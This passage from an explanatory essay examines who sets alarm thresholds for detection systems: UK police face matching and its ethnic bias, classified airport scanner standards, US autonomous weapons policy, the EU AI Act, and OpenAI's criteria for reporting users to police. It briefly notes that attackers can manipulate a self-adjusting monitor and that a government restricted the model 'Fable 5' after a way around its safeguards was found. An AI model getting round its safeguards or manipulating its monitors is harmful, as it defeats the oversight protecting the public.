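| Affected public | What the errors are like | To shift errors onto other groups | Nobody, unless they act through a formal body |
| Self-adjusting monitor | The latest scores and labels | None, but it pursues whatever target it has | Nobody |

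Developers are a good choice to set the threshold when customers lack the skill or data to do it themselves. But developers work from hit rates and false-alarm rates in tests, whereas Cazares points out that operators experience a system through its performance on real missions. Developers also rarely know the base rate at each site. Makers of cockpit warning systems met their buyers' demand for a high hit rate by accepting far too many false alarms.

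An operator can see how many alarms are real and correct a bad threshold within days, but it may know less about misses than one would expect. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of only some of its passenger security measures. Operators may also care too little about harm to strangers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the US Terrorist Screening Center accepts almost every name that agencies nominate for its watch list. An official who leaves out a future attacker risks a public inquiry, while someone wrongly listed has little power to complain. The high acceptance rate could also mean that the agencies nominate people carefully.

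A regulator can take into account harm that operators ignore, which is the best reason to involve one when misses kill bystanders. But regulators tend to overreact to the latest failure. The restrictions on Patriot crews after the second shoot-down and the US government's order on Fable 5 may be examples.

The people who suffer the errors have the strongest moral claim to say how bad those errors are. A representative panel could hear evidence about both false alarms and missed detections, which an opinion poll doesn't allow. However, a majority may accept a low threshold if the false alarms fall mostly on a minority, so letting the public choose requires some protection for the people who are outvoted.

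People chose the 5% limit on misses for the adaptive monitors that Yamada and colleagues built, and a monitor could not have justified it to anyone harmed by a miss. A monitor that adjusts itself reacts faster than any committee, but an attacker can manipulate the adjustments, so automatic changes are useful within limits that only a person can alter.

### Dividing the task

No candidate for setting the threshold has both all the knowledge and the right incentives, so it makes sense to split the task, much as Jeffrey wanted. Engineers would publish the ROC curve, analysts would estimate the base rate, and a body that answers to the people affected would decide how bad each error is. The spreadsheet that Scurich and colleagues built for aviation security uses exactly these inputs. Critics could then dispute each input separately, and nobody could present a change in how the errors are weighted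 as an improvement in the detector.

*What airline passengers want most* (Chaffee, 2017) describes a value measure that researchers developed to help the TSA make its values explicit, and reports their finding that the advantages of faster lines far outweighed the feared drawbacks. One of the researchers was a principal architect of the agency's screening system. Someone in that role knows what is practical, but shouldn't be the only one to decide how much the system's errors matter.

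The roles are also hard to separate. Suppose the accountable body decides that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. In the worked example, if analysts estimate the base rate at one in 1,000, the threshold is 1.0 and the monitor flags 16% of harmless inputs. If they estimate it at one in 10,000, the threshold rises to 2.15 and the monitor flags 1.6%. Analysts who disliked the body's decision could undo it by changing their estimate. They also influence what counts as a threat, for instance whether to include failed attacks. The body should therefore look at the expected number of misses and false alarms under several base rates before it settles on a cost ratio.

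Engineers and analysts have no ROC curve or base rate for unfamiliar threats, so the accountable body has to decide directly how many harmless people the operator may stop, how much to spend on review, and what happens by default to an input that nobody can identify. It should also say who may change the threshold in an emergency and when that change expires.

The body can publish its cost ratio and the error rates on a private test, but it should show the exact threshold only to independent auditors, because attackers could use it.

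## Who sets thresholds in practice

Few monitors have an accountable body of this kind. In one well-documented recent dispute, senior British police officers raised a threshold to protect innocent people, then reversed the change a month later because the software was producing too few leads.

### Face matching in the UK police database

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the software that searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs that score above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

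If the person in the picture is not in the database, every photograph the software returns is a false alarm. Without a threshold, the software would always return some.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both kinds of error with 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a test database of about 180,000, and 3,914 searches for people whose photograph was not. The last four columns of the table show how often searches for people not in the database returned somebody.

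| Threshold | Right person found, if on file | Wrong person returned, all | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

Newspapers and campaigners have concentrated on the results at 0.80, where the rate of false matches was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The differences between ethnic groups are far too large to be chance, but the exact ratio between the rates means little. The 0.04% for white people probably comes from a single false match, since its margin of error is as large as the figure. The rate for Black people is nearly 140 times the rate for white people at 0.80, ten times at 0.75 and about four times at 0.70.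 The lower thresholds are still worse for Black people, because they produce many more false matches.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but at that setting the software failed to find 13% of the Black volunteers who were on file, compared with 9% of the white volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers.

A false match harms the person wrongly matched in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the searched faces had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the closest false matches. The shares would be 1% and 9% for Black women, and 69% and 29% for white men.

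These rates come from a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database contains more people who happen to look alike. If false matches were spread evenly over searches, a rate of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs would become about 94% with 19 million, and a rate of 0.2% would become about 19%. False matches cluster on certain faces, so the true increase would be smaller, but the laboratory's percentages still don't show how often false matches occur in police use.

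### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

The laboratory's report confirms the error rates. The account of how police responded comes from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces. Wilding and Boffey described these documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

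Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

Whether the forces were right depends on how many of the lost matches were real, which can't be worked out from the two percentages alone. If the police pictures were as clear as the test pictures and the stricter threshold was 0.90, about 15% of the people searched for would have been on file. At the old threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned something, but only about 15 of those results would have included the right person. With the stricter threshold, the police would have lost about one real match per 100 searches and avoided 41 results that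 contained only the wrong people.

Suppose instead that everyone the police searched for was on file, but the pictures were so dark or blurred that real matches scored poorly. The stricter threshold would then have removed three-quarters of the real matches. Police pictures are certainly worse than the laboratory's, so the truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Forces could have found out by following up a random sample of the matches that the new threshold removed.

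Scottish figures suggest that false matches were a large part of the 56%. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads (2%) from 4,006 searches of two national image collections. The comparison is rough, because one of those collections serves investigations into child sexual abuse and the Scottish searches may have differed in other ways.

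The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. The Home Office does say that at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is on file in over 99% of searches. The software did not reach that rate on the laboratory's pictures at 0.85 or 0.90, so the setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a police inspectorate figure that also suggests a low threshold. In the year to March 2026, 74% of 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match.

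### Who knew, and how the government replied

The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs had learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about it only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, because ICO staff had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

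The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. It knew of nobody harmed by the bias, but thought this was "more by luck than design". The NPCC documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests by November 2025. But forces may not have recognised or reported such cases, and nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

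The government's main reply was that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. This is a safeguard, but it is weaker than two independent checks because the software has already picked out the faces that look most alike. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate later found that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough further checks, and that forces did not always record their searches.

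The police also reissued their training and guidance, while the Home Office asked for the inspection and bought a new algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in tests, the algorithm had a range of thresholds at which it found everyone who was on file and returned no false matches for any group. This is the better kind of remedy, because greater sensitivity reduces both missed matches and false ones. However, the tests again used clear pictures. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to have the algorithm working in 2026, but by November 2026 it was promising a rollout from 2027.

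Police will still control the setting under the new algorithm. The Home Office's second *Summary* (2025) leaves later changes to the national settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy".

A public consultation on new laws closed in February 2026, and the government announced the outcome on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises legislation and an independent oversight body that can enforce standards. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias and forces will have to follow a legal code of practice. In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

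These commitments leave open who will choose the threshold. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether each use was effective and acceptable, and how national standards would emerge. A requirement to test for bias would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police already had the test results when they lowered the threshold.

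Some police forces have acted on their own. Essex Police, for example, paused its live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Some people also learn that live cameras have misidentified them. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, says London police detained him for 30 minutes after a false match. He challenged the force's use of the cameras in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Someone whose old custody photograph turns up in a database search usually won't find out, and so can't challenge the match.

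### Secret standards for airport scanners

Governments decide much more directly how airport explosives detectors must perform. In the United States, a manufacturer submits its checked-baggage scanner to a government laboratory, which tests it with real explosives. The certification standard covers the types and amounts of explosive the scanner must find, how often it must find them, how many false alarms it may raise and how many bags it must process per hour. The government publishes these criteria but classifies the numbers. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 specifies which generation of equipment airports must use and by when, but the detailed performance requirements are in an unpublished Commission decision.

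A standard that limits both misses and false alarms is much better than the old specifications for cockpit warnings, which set only a hit rate. Suppose a standard requires a hit rate of at least 90% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. In the two-curve model, only a detector with a d′ of at least about 2.6 can meet it, so a manufacturer with a poor sensor can't pass just by lowering the threshold.

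Secrecy protects the details most useful to an attacker. Someone who knew which materials the standard covers, and the smallest amount of each that scanners must detect, could choose another material or carry slightly less. The overall false-alarm rate is less sensitive because anyone who watches a checkpoint long enough can estimate how many bags the staff open.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing when a setting is out of date. The US government's auditors reported in 2011 that the TSA had tightened its requirements for checked-baggage scanners in 2005 and again in 2010, while some scanners at airports were still working to the 1998 requirements. Some of those scanners already contained newer software that the TSA had not switched on. The auditors could discover this because they had access to restricted figures that travellers could not see.

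Leaks can serve the same purpose as audits, but less reliably. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government reassigned the TSA's acting head. The tests covered officers and procedures as well as machines, so they don't show that any detector's threshold was wrong.

The European Court of Justice set one limit on secrecy in 2009, when it ruled that an EU annex listing articles prohibited on aircraft could not impose obligations on individuals while it remained unpublished. The case arose after security staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave an aircraft in 2005 because he was carrying tennis rackets. It concerned what passengers may carry, so it gives them no right to know how sensitive a scanner is. A passenger whose bag triggers a false alarm can complain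 about the search, but has no practical way to argue that the threshold is too low.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

For a weapon that selects its own targets, a false alarm can kill. The January 2023 version of the main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the target and the circumstances. A person need not approve each shot, and might instead exercise judgment when deciding where and for how long to activate the weapon.

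The directive requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and designs that minimise the probability and consequences of unintended attacks. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, it should stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

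Supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, but not from testing. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption. The exemption exists because incoming missiles leave little time for human decisions, but this kind of weapon caused the Patriot deaths of 2003.

The directive sets no error rate. One number for every weapon would make little sense, because a ship's gun in an empty sea and an air defence battery under a busy flight path have very different base rates. But without a number, two reviewers can apply the same wording and accept very different risks. The Defense Science Board's estimate of millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft in Iraq suggests that reviewers should ask for the expected number of mistakes in the planned use, as well as the percentage of mistakes in a test.

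### What AI law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to regulating thresholds. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including most that identify people by their faces from a distance, and sets rules for the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Subject | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level for the purpose, with no general minimum |
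| Testing | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines in advance |
| Disclosure | Accuracy figures and known risks in the instructions, with results for particular groups where appropriate |
| Oversight | People who can understand, override or stop the system and who know the danger of trusting it too much |

The Act comes closest to assigning the choice of alarm threshold in its rule on testing, which requires the provider to define thresholds before testing. But these can be standards for the whole system, such as a maximum miss rate, rather than the score at which it raises an alarm. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, but if those allow a range of settings, the deployer chooses within it. A police force could then make the same change that British forces demanded and still follow the provider's instructions.

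For face matching, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although countries can exempt the police by law where they consider this disproportionate. The Act generally bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and Big Brother Watch wants Britain to copy this ban. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on the error rate, because outsiders can see whether a camera van is on the street.

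These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometrics and policing. Biometric Update reports that EU negotiators have provisionally agreed on a postponement. The delay would give developers more time before they must disclose accuracy figures that deployers could already use.

Laws on the most capable AI models also let developers choose thresholds but require them to document their choices. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for developers to define which risks they would accept. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a company could comply fully without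 publishing the hit rate or false-alarm rate of the classifier that guards the model.

### When an AI company calls the police

OpenAI also decides when to tell the police about a user. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may inform the police. The process therefore has two successive thresholds, one for human review and a much higher one for a police report.

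In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user had described gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided the case did not show a credible and imminent risk, and only banned the account. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police, and Canadian ministers summoned its representatives to explain why it had not done so earlier.

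OpenAI responded by loosening its criteria. Reviewers no longer need a user to state a target, method and time before treating the danger as imminent. The company said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also found that the user had opened a second account after the ban, which suggests the ban gave little protection.

The monitor had flagged this user and passed the case to people who could have acted. The miss occurred at the second threshold, and better detection software would not have prevented it. A report might not have stopped the attack, because the police would have had to judge the same ambiguous messages eight months before it happened.

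One terrible miss doesn't prove that the old threshold was too high. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack, and a reporting rule flags 90 of them and one in every 1,000 innocent users. The police would receive about 100,000 reports about innocent people, more than 1,000 for each report about someone planning an attack. Some of those innocent people would be novelists, or frightened teenagers who had told a chatbot something they would tell nobody else. Human reviewers can make far fewer errors than one in 1,000, but they need a strict criterion.

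Still, leaving this decision wholly to a company is hard to defend. OpenAI gets much of the bad publicity when a missed threat becomes known, but a needless report mostly harms innocent users and the police. Customers dislike surveillance, so the company had reason to avoid reporting users before the shooting, and afterwards it had reason to report too much. Outsiders could judge the new criteria if OpenAI published how many users it reports each year and police forces said how many of those reports revealed a real danger.

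### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who chose | Who knew | Who could challenge it | What prompted a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK face matching | Police chiefs | Police and the Home Office, but not the data regulator | Police forces, and in principle the courts | A bias test, then complaints about lost leads |
| Airport detectors | Governments | Officials, manufacturers and auditors with access | Auditors, with very little scope for passengers | New threats, audits and covert tests |
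| US autonomous weapons | Military officials, for each weapon | The military and its reviewers | Officials in the approval process | For Patriot, the deaths of friendly aircrew |
| Reports by OpenAI | The company | The public knew the general rule, but not its decisions | Employees, with no formal appeal for users | A mass shooting |

The British police's first threshold change is the only one in this table made because someone had measured an unacceptable rate of false alarms. They reversed it because forces immediately noticed that they had fewer leads, while the people who no longer wrongly appeared in search results had no way of knowing it. Deaths prompted the changes at OpenAI and in the Patriot batteries, and the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning of one way around its safeguards.

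A single case can reveal a fault that tests overlooked, as the Tornado's silent failure did, but it can't show how often a monitor errs in the other direction. Each British police force could still measure this by following up a random sample of searches, including some where the software returned nobody, and reporting the results and the threshold it used to the new watchdog.
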